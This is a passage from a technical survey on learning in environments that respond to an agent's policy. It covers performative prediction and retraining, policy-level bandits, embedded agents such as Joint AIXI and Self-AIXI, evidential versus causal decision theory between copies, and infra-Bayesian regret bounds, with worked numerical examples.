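Here $s$ is the sensitivity of the data, the most the distribution can shift when the parameters move one unit. The loss must have upward curvature of at least $\kappa$ in the parameters, and $\beta$ limits how quickly its gradient changes with the parameters and the data. Each round of retraining multiplies the distance from the stable model by at most $s\beta/\kappa$. If this factor is ½, ten rounds shrink the distance more than a thousandfold. The distance between a stable and an optimal model is at most $2Ls/\kappa$, where $L$ limits how quickly the loss changes with the data, so the two are close if the feedback is weak.

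The survey *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) stresses that retraining is not guaranteed to converge if any of the three assumptions about sensitivity, curvature and smoothness fails. In one counterexample from Perdomo and colleagues, the outcome is 0 if the model predicts at least ½, and 1 otherwise. No single model is stable, and retraining alternates between predicting 0 and predicting 1, wrong by 1 every time, like the learner that keeps fleeing from one city to the other.

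Retraining on older data as well can help. *Tight Lower Bounds and Improved Convergence in Performative Prediction* (Khorsandi, Gupta and Mofakhami, 2024) proves that this converges for a broader class of problems and reports faster convergence in experiments. In the counterexample, predicting the average of all outcomes so far would give 0, 1, ½, ⅓, ½, ⅖ and so on, converging to ½, the optimal prediction.

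*The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (Farina and Perdomo, 2026) shows how to obtain stability without assuming anything about how the data respond. The method runs any no-regret algorithm for $T$ rounds, then picks one of the resulting $T$ models at random for each use. On the data from this mixture, no single model would outperform it by more than the algorithm's regret divided by $T$. Finding a single stable model, however, can be at least as hard as computing a Nash equilibrium. The mixture may still be far from optimal, because the guarantee concerns external regret, which holds the data fixed, while optimality would require low policy regret.

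In *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, Hardt (2026) considers feedback that is too strong to meet the original condition. In one example, a platform predicts how long people will watch each video and promotes the videos with the highest predictions. Suppose average watch time is the video's quality plus twice the prediction. Ordinary retraining then diverges, because each round doubles any error. A penalty on large predictions can prevent this. With a penalty of weight 4, the error shrinks by 60% per round, and the predictions converge to a third of each video's quality. These predictions rank the videos correctly, but actual watch time is five times as long as predicted.

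*Performative Reinforcement Learning*, by Mandal, Triantafyllou and Radanovic (2022), extends stability to policies that change both rewards and transitions. It proves that repeated optimization converges if a penalty on concentrated behaviour is strong enough, but the required penalty can be very large. With 10 states, a discount factor of 0.9, fixed transitions and a reward sensitivity of 0.01, the penalty's weight must be about 76,000. Total discounted reward cannot exceed 10 if each reward is at most 1, so the theorem then guarantees a stable solution to a problem in which the rewards hardly matter. *Performative Reinforcement Learning with Linear Markov Decision Process* (2024) extends the approach to larger state spaces with linear structure and bounds the distance between stable and optimal policies.

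### Trying whole policies

The direct remedy is to have the learner choose between whole policies. It starts with a list of candidates, including ones that look worse in comparisons of single actions. It applies mini-batching to these policies instead of to actions, following each one long enough for the environment to respond to it. A bandit algorithm such as EXP3 compares their average results.

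In Newcomb's problem, a learner that tries each pure policy once finds that always one-boxing earns 10 and always two-boxing earns 5. The predictor responds immediately to the current policy, so the learner does not need to keep each policy for several rounds. The task is therefore an ordinary bandit problem. With ten candidate policies and rewards between 0 and 1, EXP3's regret bound over a million rounds is about 0.013 per round.

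If the environment remembers the learner's last $m$ policies, mini-batching gives the guarantee. For $K$ candidates, the policy regret bound from Arora and colleagues is approximately

$$(m+1)(7K\ln K)^{1/3}\,T^{2/3}.$$

With $m=1$ and a million rounds, the bound is 0.11 per round for ten candidate policies. A problem with 10 states and 2 actions has 1,024 deterministic policies that depend only on the current state. Including all of them raises the bound to 0.74 per round. Better algorithms can improve the constants but, as explained earlier, not the $T^{2/3}$ rate. The guarantee is also only relative to the policies on the list.

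When similar models have similar effects, a learner can rule out some candidates without trying them. In *Regret Minimization with Performative Feedback*, Jagadeesan, Zrnic and Mendler-Dünner (2022) use data collected under one predictive model to score any other model. If the data shift only slightly between two models, this score is close to the other model's true performance. Their regret bound grows roughly as $T^{(d+1)/(d+2)}$, where $d$ measures how many directions the search has to cover. Leaving out constants, the bound per round after a million rounds is 0.01 for $d=1$ and 0.32 for $d=10$. Jagadeesan and colleagues point out that methods that only find stable models generally have regret proportional to $T$, because a stable model can be worse than the best one in every round.

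Chen and Huang (2025), in *Achieve Performatively Optimal Policy for Performative Reinforcement Learning*, compare the values of slightly different policies, including the effect of the environment's response to each, to estimate which changes to the policy improve performance. Their method is the first to reach a performatively optimal policy in polynomial time. It requires the environment to respond smoothly, the policy to visit every state often enough, and a bonus for random behaviour to outweigh the environment's response. The resulting policy is optimal for the reward including that bonus.

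*Defensive Universal Learning with Experts*, by Poland and Hutter (2005), goes to the other extreme and makes every computable strategy a candidate. Their algorithm follows one strategy at a time, for periods that grow longer. In the long run, its average loss is no higher than that of any computable strategy on the history that actually occurs. But the periods grow slowly, with the $t$-th lasting $t^{1/16}$ rounds, rounded down. Against tit-for-tat, with the payoffs used earlier, cooperation looks better than defection only in periods of at least three rounds, which begin after about 43 million periods. A good strategy that takes 500 bits to describe also starts with a weight of only $2^{-500}$. Poland and Hutter doubt that the method is fast enough for most practical purposes.

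### When trying policies fails

Trying policies can do permanent harm. In Poland and Hutter's "heaven-hell" example, a single curse sends the agent to hell forever, and the algorithm eventually tries cursing. In a variant, an agent in hell at time $t$ can return to heaven by praying for $t$ steps in a row. The algorithm still almost surely ends up in hell, because it keeps interrupting the prayers to explore. *On the Possibility of Learning in Reactive Environments with Arbitrary Dependence* (2008) identifies a condition called value-stability. Roughly, it requires that after mistakes the agent can still recover the best long-run average reward, and do so quickly enough. For any countable class of value-stable environments, some policy achieves the best possible long-run average reward in all of them.

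The environment also has to respond to the candidate being tested. A predictor that reads the whole learning algorithm may instead respond to how often the algorithm will one-box over its lifetime. Following "always one-box" for a hundred rounds then barely changes the prediction, and two-boxing looks better in every comparison. The same problem arises if an autonomous car changes its driving style every day, as in the original experiment. Its manufacturer would learn more by giving every car in one city the same style for several months, until other drivers knew what to expect.

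Copies have to change policy together to learn to cooperate. Suppose two copies of a bandit algorithm each choose between "always cooperate" and "always defect" for blocks of ten rounds. If they share the same random seed and see the same rewards, they always choose the same policy. Cooperation then earns an average of 2 per round and defection earns 1, so both learn to cooperate. If each copy chooses at random independently, one copy's choice to cooperate does not make the other more likely to cooperate in that block. Defection then earns 1 more per round on average, so both learn to defect.

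Some methods avoid the search by reasoning about policies directly. Aryal and colleagues built an infra-Bayesian agent, which maximizes its worst-case expected reward over a set of hypotheses, and it chose the optimal policy in Newcomb's problem. Bell and colleagues mention training a model to predict reward from the whole policy instead of from single actions, but they leave open how practical this would be.

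### Signs that rewards depend on the policy

One sign that the environment responds to the policy is that an action's average reward changes with how often the learner takes it. In Newcomb's problem, the average reward of both actions falls by 5 when $p$ falls from 1 to 0.5, but the difference between them stays the same. An analyst who records only that difference will miss the dependence, so each action's average reward should be recorded separately for different periods of training, along with the action probabilities in each period.

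Another sign is that updates repeatedly produce less reward than the learner predicted. A learner that has always taken one box and then discovers two-boxing expects a reward of 15, but its reward falls to 5 once the predictor responds. Endless switching between actions, especially in lengthening cycles, may also indicate that each action becomes less attractive once the learner adopts it.

For models retrained on their own data, Hardt shows that one can calculate the strength of the feedback from three consecutive versions. In the coin example, the first three values of $\theta$ are 0, 0.2 and 0.24. The second change is a fifth of the first, so the feedback strength is 0.2, which gives a stable value of 0.25 without further retraining. However, this works only if nothing else changes. If there were no feedback and the coin's underlying bias $\mu$ rose from 0.2 to 0.24 between the two rounds,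 retraining would produce the same three values.

Redeploying an old policy or model can help separate these explanations. If the environment responds only to the current policy, the old rewards should return once the environment has adjusted, but they generally will not if the world has changed for other reasons. They may also fail to return if the environment still responds to earlier policies, as when other drivers keep cutting off a car that used to be timid.

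Once training has converged, the absence of such signs is only weak evidence that the environment does not respond to the policy. A learner that almost always takes two boxes sees stable rewards of about 5, accurate predictions and no oscillation. When it occasionally tries taking one box, it almost always gets nothing, just as it would if the opaque box were empty whatever the policy.

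## Agents that predict their own actions

An agent that meets a copy of itself could reason that the copy will probably do the same as it does. The Bayesian agents described so far cannot reason this way about a single choice, because they have beliefs about how the environment responds to an action but take the action itself as given. If the agent is instead part of its world, as Demski and Garrabrant propose, its actions are events in that world, and a complete model of the world has to predict them too.

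### What an action causes and what it reveals

Suppose an agent is about to play one round of the prisoner's dilemma. It does not yet know whether its own program will cooperate or defect, and considers the two equally likely. It is 60% sure that the other player runs the same program. Otherwise, the other player's program is equally likely to do either, independently of the agent's. The four possible outcomes then have these probabilities:

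| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent cooperates** | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| **Agent defects** | 0.1 | 0.4 |

Evidential decision theory evaluates an action by what the agent should expect if it learns that it has taken that action. If the agent cooperates, the other player cooperates with probability 80%, so cooperating earns 1.6 on average. If the agent defects, the other player cooperates with probability 20%, so defecting earns 1.4.

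Causal decision theory evaluates an action by what it causes. The agent's choice has no effect on the other player, who cooperates with probability 50% either way, so cooperating earns 1 on average and defecting earns 2. More generally, if the agent assigns probability $\alpha$ to facing a copy of itself, the evidential values are $1+\alpha$ for cooperating and $2-\alpha$ for defecting. An evidential agent therefore cooperates if $\alpha$ is above ½, while a causal agent always defects.

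The best argument for defecting is that the two programs run separately and cannot influence each other. A friend who could see the other player's choice would advise the agent to defect whatever that choice was, because defecting earns 1 more. The agent already knows what the friend would say, so it might as well defect.

The best argument for cooperating applies to exact copies that do not randomize. They always choose the same action, so each gets 2 if they cooperate and 1 if they defect. A causal agent that is undecided between the two actions expects 2 from defecting, but it would get 1. If it foresees its own defection, it correctly expects 1 but still prefers to defect.

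Meulemans and colleagues accept the causal calculation for an agent outside the system it models, because its actions are outside interventions. They argue that if the agent is inside the system, its decision is one of the events to predict, and ignoring what the decision reveals makes the predictions less accurate. They also choose the evidential calculation for a practical reason, since current sequence models estimate conditional probabilities, from which one cannot easily calculate the effects of interventions.

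### Joint AIXI

Wyeth and Hutter study the most direct way to extend AIXI's predictions to its own actions. Joint AIXI predicts the alternating actions and percepts as one sequence, using a simplicity-weighted mixture of hypotheses. To evaluate an action, it adds the action to the history and uses the mixture to predict what comes next. Adding the action increases the weight of hypotheses that gave it a high probability, so joint AIXI is an evidential agent.

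Requiring the hypotheses to predict actions can interfere with learning about percepts. In one environment, the agent chooses 0 or 1 and receives its choice as the reward. Wyeth and Hutter prove that for some infinite sequence of actions, the probability that joint AIXI's mixture assigns to the correct rewards for the first n actions tends to zero as n grows. With AIXI's ordinary mixture, this probability stays above a fixed positive number for every n.

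The ordinary mixture contains the hypothesis that each reward copies the agent's action, and this hypothesis never loses weight because it does not have to predict the actions. To keep its weight in the joint mixture, it would also have to predict the actions about as well as the mixture does. No computation can approximate such a hypothesis from below, because if one could, the failure could not occur. Wyeth and Hutter point out that the version of AIXI based on reflective oracles avoids this problem, because its hypothesis class includes the process that generates the agent's actions.

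Solomonoff normalization partly remedies Joint AIXI's failure. The mixture's probabilities for the next symbol can add up to less than 1 because some of its programs stop producing output, and normalization rescales them to add up to 1. Wyeth and Hutter prove that in any deterministic environment in the class, the rescaled probability of the correct percept tends to 1, even if an adversary chooses the actions.

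In the example, joint AIXI keeps giving too much probability to there being no further output, not to the wrong reward. If it gives probability 0.6 to the correct reward, 0.001 to the wrong one and the rest to no further output, rescaling the two reward probabilities to sum to 1 raises the 0.6 to 0.998. Wyeth and Hutter doubt that rescaling also works for environments that involve chance, but the question is open.

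The failure also depends on a worst-case sequence of actions that no computer program can produce. Joint AIXI is not computable either, so it might choose these actions itself, but nobody has shown that it would. Wyeth and Hutter therefore leave open whether joint AIXI learns to behave well in reasonable environments.

Wyeth and Hutter also describe a mixture in which hypotheses gain weight only by predicting percepts. Up to a constant factor, it gives every sequence of percepts at least as much probability as either AIXI's mixture or joint AIXI's, so it learns that the reward repeats the action. But the agent's latest action no longer counts as evidence about which hypothesis is true. They remark that this mixture seems to give some weight to both decision theories but evaluates them by causal standards.

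### Self-AIXI

Self-AIXI, which Catt and colleagues proposed in 2023, predicts its own actions for a different purpose, to avoid planning far ahead. It has a mixture $\xi$ over environments and a separate mixture $\zeta$ over policies that it might be following. At each step, it chooses the action with the highest expected reward on the assumption that its later actions will follow $\zeta$:

$$a_t \in \arg\max_a Q_{\xi^\zeta}(h_{<t}, a)$$

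Self-AIXI plans one step ahead, but its effective horizon can grow. As its self-model learns to predict choices that already include one step of planning, adding another step is equivalent to planning two, and so on. Catt and colleagues proved, under two assumptions, that Self-AIXI eventually does as well as full planning.

One assumption was a grain of truth about the agent itself, meaning that the mixture $\zeta$ gives positive weight to the policy Self-AIXI actually follows. That policy depends on $\zeta$, so the assumption is circular, as it is when two agents predict each other. Catt and colleagues did not show that a suitable mixture exists. Wyeth and colleagues supplied one using reflective oracles, which let a program use predictions of its own behaviour without contradiction.

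The other assumption was that the self-model does not become a much worse guide when the agent does something unusual. To see why this matters, suppose that $\gamma = 0.9$ and the agent can either stay where it is, for a reward of 0.5 per step, or enter a corridor. Entering earns 0. The agent can then continue, which earns 1 at every later step, or turn back, which earns 0 for that step and returns it to where it started.

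Going all the way is worth 0.9, compared with 0.5 for staying. But if the agent's self-model gives only a 10% chance of going on once it is in the corridor, entering seems to be worth about 0.45, so the agent stays. The self-model is wrong, because once in the corridor the agent would see that going on is better, but it never finds this out because it never enters. Planning two steps ahead would solve this case, but a longer corridor would cause the same problem.

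Catt and colleagues conjectured that all reasonable hypothesis classes satisfy this assumption. Meulemans and colleagues disprove this for simplicity-weighted priors. For any fixed number of planning steps, they construct a computable environment and a programming language for measuring simplicity. With these, the agent never reaches optimal behaviour by its own standards, even though its prior contains a grain of truth. The assumption becomes unnecessary if the number of planning steps grows without limit.

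Self-AIXI would still defect against its copy in a single prisoner's dilemma if it knew that the other player chooses independently. It keeps its beliefs about its own policy separate from its beliefs about the environment, so learning that its own policy cooperates would not change its prediction of the other player's action.

### Beliefs about whole universes

Meulemans and colleagues combine the two sets of beliefs. Their embedded Bayesian agent has a prior over universes, each of which specifies both the agent's own behaviour and everything else. If universe $\lambda$ has weight $w(\lambda \mid h_{<t})$ before the agent acts, its weight after action $a_t$ is

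$$w(\lambda \mid h_{<t}a_t) = w(\lambda \mid h_{<t})\,\frac{\lambda(a_t \mid h_{<t})}{\rho(a_t \mid h_{<t})},$$

where $\rho$ is the mixture of all the universes. The agent predicts the next percept with these new weights. A causal agent would use the old ones.

When planning, the agent calculates how each action it might take would change its beliefs, and chooses the policy with the highest expected reward. It therefore acts as if its choice determined which universe it is in. Meulemans and colleagues compare this with functional decision theory, which asks what would follow if the agent's decision procedure produced a different output. A different output is mathematically impossible for a deterministic program, and nobody has given a satisfactory account of how to reason about it. An embedded Bayesian agent does not need such an account, because it is uncertain which program it is running.

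An action is evidence about other agents only if the prior links the agent's policy $\pi$ to its environment $\nu$. Meulemans and colleagues measure this link by the degree of functional similarity,

$$S = \log_2 \frac{w(\pi,\nu)}{w(\pi)\,w(\nu)}.$$

In the table above, both players are cooperators with probability 0.4, and each player is a cooperator with probability 0.5. The similarity is therefore $\log_2(0.4/0.25)$, or about 0.68 bits. If the prior treats all policies and environments as independent, the similarity is always zero and the agent behaves like an ordinary Bayesian agent.

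Two agents can be similar because they share an origin, such as the same base model, or because they have found the same solution to a similar problem. An agent can use its model of itself to predict how a similar agent will behave in a situation that neither has faced before. Averaged over the universes in the prior, predictions that take the links between agents into account are never worse than predictions that ignore them.

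Meulemans and colleagues argue that a preference for simple hypotheses favours similarity. If an agent's program takes 1,000 bits to describe, two unrelated agents of that size take about 2,000 bits, but two copies of the same agent take only slightly more than 1,000. They prove that simplicity-weighted priors always link policies to environments, and that some pairs have arbitrarily high similarity.

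Such a prior need not make copies likely in any particular game, because describing the same agent and an opponent who always defects also takes only slightly more than 1,000 bits. The agent has to learn from experience which kind of opponent it faces.

### Two copies who do not know that they are copies

In an example from Meulemans and colleagues, two identical agents play the prisoner's dilemma repeatedly, and each cares only about the current round. Each assigns probability $\alpha$ to the other having the same policy, and probability $1-\alpha$ to the two policies being independent draws from a common distribution over deterministic policies.

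The agents always act alike, because they have the same program and see the same history. Each round makes a copy more probable, since two independent policies would probably have differed by now. Let $m_k$ be the probability that a randomly drawn policy defects in the first $k$ rounds if the other player does too. After $k$ rounds of mutual defection, the probability of a copy is

$$\frac{\alpha}{\alpha+(1-\alpha)\,m_k}.$$

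Cooperation has the higher evidential value once this probability exceeds ½, as in the single round above. Suppose that $\alpha$ is 10%, that 5% of policies would defect forever, and that half of the rest drop out each round. Then $m_k = 0.05 + 0.95/2^k$, and the agents' beliefs change as follows.

| Rounds of mutual defection so far | $m_k$ | Probability of a copy | Next action |
|---|---|---|---|
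| 0 | 1 | 0.10 | Defect |
| 1 | 0.525 | 0.17 | Defect |
| 2 | 0.288 | 0.28 | Defect |
| 3 | 0.169 | 0.40 | Defect |
| 4 | 0.109 | 0.504 | Cooperate |

Both agents cooperate from the fifth round on, and each further match makes them more confident. If one of them instead met an opponent who always defects, it would lose 1 in the fifth round, conclude that the opponent is not a copy, and go back to defecting.

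If $\alpha$ is only 4%, the probability each agent assigns to facing a copy never rises above about 45%, because it might instead be facing one of the 5% of policies that always defect. Both agents then defect forever, even though they are copies.

### Equilibria between embedded agents

Mutual cooperation in a single prisoner's dilemma is not a Nash equilibrium, so Meulemans and colleagues need other concepts to describe where such agents end up. In an ε-subjective embedded equilibrium, two conditions hold for each player:

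- The player's policy is a best response according to its own mixture, counting its actions as evidence.
- The player's predictions about the course of play are within ε of the true probabilities.

The mixture must also give every possible history a positive probability. Otherwise, the agent could not calculate what an action with probability zero would reveal.

In an exact subjective embedded equilibrium, predictions are perfect, so a player who never defects assigns zero probability to its own defection. This leaves its prediction of what happens if it defects undefined. Meulemans and colleagues define that prediction by taking a limit. Suppose a player's model gives mutual cooperation probability $1-\delta$ and mutual defection probability $\delta$. For any positive $\delta$, defecting is certain evidence that the other player defects too, so cooperating earns 2 and defecting earns 1.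 As $\delta$ approaches zero, the predicted probability of mutual cooperation approaches 1, and cooperating remains the best response.

Whether cooperating is a best response depends on the choice of limit. If the small probability $\delta$ were assigned to the outcome where the player defects alone, defecting would be evidence of a reward of 3, and cooperating would no longer be a best response. In the limit, both models predict the same course of play, so play between two cooperators cannot be evidence for one model over the other.

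The embedded equilibrium removes this freedom by having all players use the same standard to evaluate actions. It requires a set of possible universes, such as those in which both players run the same program, and a distribution $q$ over them. Each player uses the true probabilities to evaluate actions it sometimes takes, and $q$ to evaluate actions it never takes. The players are in an embedded equilibrium if their actual policies are in the set and each policy is a best response by this standard.

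Suppose both players always cooperate, and let $d$ be the probability under $q$ that one player defects if the other does. Defecting would earn $3-2d$ in expectation, so mutual cooperation is an embedded equilibrium if $d$ is at least ½. If $q$ contains only identical deterministic programs, mutual defection is not an embedded equilibrium, because a defector would expect the other player to cooperate if it did.

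A Nash equilibrium is the special case in which $q$ leaves the other players' policies unchanged. A correlated equilibrium does not allow this kind of cooperation, because a player who departs from its recommendation still expects the others to follow theirs. Every embedded equilibrium is also a subjective embedded equilibrium, but some subjective embedded equilibria produce play that no embedded equilibrium does.

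### The convergence theorem

Meulemans and colleagues prove a counterpart of Kalai and Lehrer's theorem for infinitely repeated games. It has the following conditions:

- The players see one another's actions and know their own rewards.
- Each player's mixture gives positive weight to the true universe, including the player's own policy.
- Each mixture gives positive probability to every history.
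- Each player's policy is an exact best response to its mixture, counting actions as evidence.

Then, for any $\varepsilon > 0$, there is a time from which play is an ε-subjective embedded equilibrium with probability greater than $1-\varepsilon$. As in the original proof, Blackwell and Dubins's theorem implies that the predictions become accurate, but each player now also predicts its own actions. If the prior treats the players as independent, the result is again approximate Nash play.

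If all players have the same mixture, play also approaches that of an ε-embedded equilibrium. This does not ensure cooperation, because the two agents with $\alpha$ at 4% have the same mixture and still defect forever.

The condition on weights is as hard to meet for embedded agents as it is for ordinary Bayesian players. Meulemans and colleagues show that reflective oracles can solve this problem for embedded agents too, and they construct an alternative, the reflective universal inductor.

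### The reflective universal inductor

The reflective universal inductor uses an oracle that answers questions only about one mixture $\rho$, whereas a reflective oracle answers questions about individual programs. For example, the inductor's oracle can be asked whether $\rho$ gives a probability greater than $p$ that the next bit after history $h$ is 1. The mixture averages over programs that may consult the same oracle. When the probability is exactly $p$, the oracle may answer at random, which again prevents contradictions. Meulemans and colleagues prove that such an oracle exists for every prior that a computation can approximate from below, but it may not be unique.

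The reflective universal inductor is closer to an ordinary simplicity-weighted mixture than the version based on reflective oracles is. If a program runs forever without output, a reflective oracle can assign the missing probability to either bit, which affects the mixture's forecasts in ways unrelated to simplicity. The inductor leaves this probability out.

The construction has two limitations. First, all agents must use the same prior, while a reflective oracle lets them have different ones. Second, before producing each bit of output, a program must set a limit on how many times it will query the construction's oracle. Exact planning can require infinitely many queries, so the agents can only plan approximately and a finite number of steps ahead.

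If the agents plan further ahead over time and their errors shrink to zero, their policies belong to the class. They then converge to an approximate subjective embedded equilibrium in which their private histories may be correlated. As with reflective oracles, the agents are not computable and must all use the same oracle. Meulemans and colleagues expect any practical approximation, such as a neural sequence model, to violate the grain of truth condition, and they leave open how much of the benefit would remain.

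### What convergence promises about reward

An agent in a subjective embedded equilibrium earns roughly what it expects. Its expectations about other policies can be completely wrong, so the equilibrium does not guarantee that the agent earns close to as much as it could.

If agents also have to learn their rewards, the guarantee rules out almost no behavior. Meulemans and colleagues prove that in any environment, any combination of deterministic policies is part of some subjective embedded equilibrium. Suppose two players could both earn 1 by pressing a button, but neither ever presses it and both earn 0. If each believes that pressing would also earn 0, never pressing is a best response, and neither ever sees evidence against this belief.

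Ordinary Bayesian agents can get stuck in this way too, as the earlier disaster environment example showed. Embedded agents can also get stuck for another reason, because they can take a change in their own behaviour as evidence that they are in a bad universe. They may then avoid a better policy even if they do not believe it would cause harm.

When rewards are unknown, an ordinary agent can also cooperate as an embedded agent does. Meulemans and colleagues give an example of an ordinary agent that believes its environment may copy its action. After the two players' moves have matched often enough, the agent cooperates because it thinks this will cause the other player to cooperate. The belief is false, but its predictions are correct for the moves actually played. The agent's behaviour therefore does not show whether it reasons causally or evidentially.

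Exploration could correct false beliefs about untaken actions. Meulemans and colleagues suggest adapting Thompson sampling to embedded agents but have not done so.

Exploration also makes cooperation between copies harder. As explained earlier, copies that explore independently learn to defect. The definition of an embedded equilibrium also rules out cooperation when there is even a little independent randomness, because players evaluate any action they sometimes take by its true probabilities.

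Copies that use the same random numbers can still learn to cooperate. But random exploration, whether the copies' random numbers are shared or independent, does not directly test what a deliberate defection would reveal. The argument for cooperation relies on two programs reaching the same decision for the same reasons, and a random choice shows only how their random numbers are related.

### How defenders of causal decision theory respond

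Cooperators who meet copies of themselves earn more than defectors who do. Defenders of causal decision theory reply that this comparison is unfair because the two groups face different opponents. Cooperators earn 2 only because they meet cooperators, and a defector in the same position would earn 3. The philosopher David Lewis gave the same reply about Newcomb's problem. An agent that takes both boxes gets less because the boxes held less money, and it would have gotten even less by leaving the $1,000 behind.

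Another objection is that evidential reasoning can confuse avoiding bad news with preventing bad events. Suppose a gene causes both a liking for coffee and heart disease, while coffee itself is harmless. Drinking coffee is then evidence of having the gene, so an evidential agent might give up coffee, although this would not reduce its risk of heart disease.

A common reply is that the agent can usually notice its liking for coffee before it decides. Once it takes this into account, drinking the coffee reveals nothing more about the gene. The same reply creates a problem for cooperation between copies. If an embedded agent has already learned that it will cooperate, then cooperating tells it nothing new about its copy. The case for cooperating then depends entirely on the agent's belief about what defecting would reveal, and its experience has not tested that belief.

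A designer who chooses one program to run in both places causes both players' behaviour, so with these payoffs causal and evidential decision theory both favour a program that cooperates with its copy. The two theories disagree only about what a program should do if it evaluates its own action once both copies are running.

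## Guarantees that do not need a true hypothesis

An agent inside its world can rarely include the true environment among its hypotheses, because that environment contains the agent and often other agents just as complex. Appel and Kosoy (2025), in *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making*, also point out that the physical world performs far more computation than any agent in it can. A class of hypotheses that included an exact description of the world would be too large to use. Guarantees can instead rest on simple facts about a complicated world, or on advice that works even if nobody can explain why.

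### Infra-Bayesianism

Infra-Bayesianism, which Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel have developed since 2020, uses hypotheses that describe the environment only in part. A hypothesis $h$ gives every action $a$ its own set $h(a)$ of probability distributions over outcomes. The environment may pick any distribution in the set, and may pick differently each time in response to everything that has happened so far. The agent judges an action by its worst case, the lowest expected reward under any distribution in the action's set:

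$$V_h(a)=\min_{P\in h(a)}\mathbb{E}_P[r\mid a],\qquad V_h=\max_a V_h(a).$$

If $h$ is true of the environment, the agent's regret over $T$ rounds is

$$R_T=T\,V_h-\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=1}^{T}r_t\Big].$$

Suppose a learner plays the prisoner's dilemma in blocks of ten rounds, and either cooperates or defects for a whole block. One hypothesis is that the other player always cooperates if the learner cooperated in the previous round, and may otherwise do anything. A block of cooperation then earns at least 18, because the other player can defect only in the first round. A block of defection is guaranteed only 10. The hypothesis is true of tit-for-tat and of many players too complicated for the learner to model. Against any of them, a learner with low regret averages at least about 1.8 per round in the long run. If several of the learner's hypotheses are true, its guarantee comes from the one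 with the highest $V_h$.

This guarantee does not need the independence assumption, because $V_h$ depends only on the hypothesis and the comparison does not involve how the environment would have treated another policy. Even if the environment contains a copy of the learner, the copy's action probabilities are a function of the history for a given learner, and the definition covers environments that respond to the history in any way the hypothesis allows.

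The guarantee may still be weak. In single rounds against a copy that draws its own random numbers, a hypothesis that allows the other player to do anything guarantees a payoff of only 1, which the learner gets by defecting. If the copies share their random numbers and always act alike, the hypothesis that their moves match is true and guarantees a payoff of 2. Low regret does not show that the learner chose the best program to run in both places, because a different learner would face a different copy.

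### Regret bounds for partial hypotheses

Kosoy (2024), in *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits*, treats the problem as a zero-sum game in which an adversary picks the distribution, and measures regret against the value of that game. For classes of hypotheses loosely similar to linear bandits, where an arm's average reward is a linear function of its features, regret grows roughly as $\sqrt{T}$. The bound is also proportional to the square of the class's dimension, and Appel and Kosoy reduced this factor to the dimension itself.

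Appel and Kosoy also bound regret for reinforcement learning where each transition may follow any distribution in an unknown set. For $T$ episodes of $H$ steps, with $S$ states and $A$ actions, their bound is $\tilde O(H\sqrt{S^3AT})$, compared with $\tilde O(H^2\sqrt[3]{SAT^2})$ in earlier work. With 10 states, 2 actions, 10 steps and a million episodes, the bound per episode falls from about 2.7 to 0.45, ignoring constants and logarithms. They measure regret against the worst-case value because regret against the best policy in hindsight can grow exponentially with $H$ in such problems.

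These bounds do not limit how much computation the learner needs. *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits* (Kosoy and Pathak, 2026) gives the first polynomial-time algorithm with regret of about $\sqrt{T}$ for a special case. In that case, the arms and the outcomes each form a ball, and a hypothesis is a set of linear equations that link the arm to the average outcome.

The learner keeps a set of average outcomes that it considers plausible and repeatedly plays the arm with the best worst case, giving less weight to less plausible outcomes. If the observed average is too far from the plausible ones, it enlarges the set. Each enlargement at least doubles a measure of the set's size, so this can happen only about $\log T$ times. Between enlargements, the learner earns close to $V_h$ or more. It never has to learn about outcomes that the adversary could produce but does not.

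The problem becomes NP-hard with small changes, such as making the outcomes probability vectors instead of points in a ball. But EXP3 is enough when there are few arms. The best arm earns at least $V_h$ per round on average, so low external regret implies low regret in this sense too.

### Expressing Newcomb's problem

A hypothesis that assigns outcomes to single actions cannot precisely describe a predictor of the agent's policy. In Newcomb's problem, it could only set lower bounds of 0 on the reward for one-boxing and 5 for two-boxing, so the agent would take both boxes. The essay *belief functions and decision theory* addresses this with the Nirvana trick. The trick replaces the predictor with a set of ordinary environments, one for each deterministic policy that the predictor might expect, and adds a fictional rule that an agent who acts against the prediction receives an infinite reward.

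| | Predictor expects one-boxing | Predictor expects two-boxing | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Take one box** | 10 | ∞ | 10 |
| **Take both boxes** | ∞ | 5 | 5 |

A wrong prediction is never the worst case, so the agent plans as if the predictor is always right and takes one box.

Infinite rewards fit badly with learning theory, and a finite reward does not work for every problem. The expected bonus for being mispredicted has to exceed the loss from the wrong prediction. Suppose the bonus is 100 and the loss is 5. If the prediction is about a situation that arises with probability 1%, the expected bonus is only 1, and the agent again plans for a wrong prediction. A situation 40 steps in the future causes the same problem, because with $\gamma=0.9$ the bonus is discounted to about 1.5.

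Some wrong predictions prevent the situation that would test them. Suppose both boxes are transparent, and the predictor fills the second only if it expects the agent to leave the first behind on seeing the second full. An agent wrongly expected to take both finds the second box empty, so it can never show the prediction was wrong. Even an infinite reward has no effect if its probability is zero. The essay handles such cases by allowing probabilities that are arbitrarily small but not zero, which complicates the mathematics. Its policies are also deterministic, so an agent that needs to randomize must use a coin or some other device in the environment.

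### Experiments with an infra-Bayesian agent

Aryal and colleagues built the first working infra-Bayesian reinforcement learning agent, for problems with finitely many outcomes and no changing state. The agent stores a finite list of candidates, each consisting of a probability distribution $\mu$, a scale $\lambda$ and an offset $b$. A candidate's value for a reward function $f$ is $\lambda\,\mathbb{E}_\mu[f]+b$, and the agent chooses the policy whose lowest value across the list is highest. When an observation rules out some outcomes, the agent removes them from $\mu$ and adds their expected reward to $b$.

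The offset keeps the agent from abandoning a good plan halfway. Suppose a fair coin is tossed. Tails gives a reward of 1 in environment A and 0 in environment B. After heads, the agent can play safe for a reward of 0.4 in both environments, or take a risk that gives 0 in A and 1 in B. Before the toss, planning to take the risk has an expected reward of 0.5 in both environments, while planning to play safe has 0.7 in A but only 0.2 in B, so taking the risk has the better worst case. If the agent ignored tails after seeing heads, it would compare a worst case of 0 for the risk with 0.4 for playing safe, and play safe. With an offset of 0.5 for A and 0 for B, it still takes the risk.

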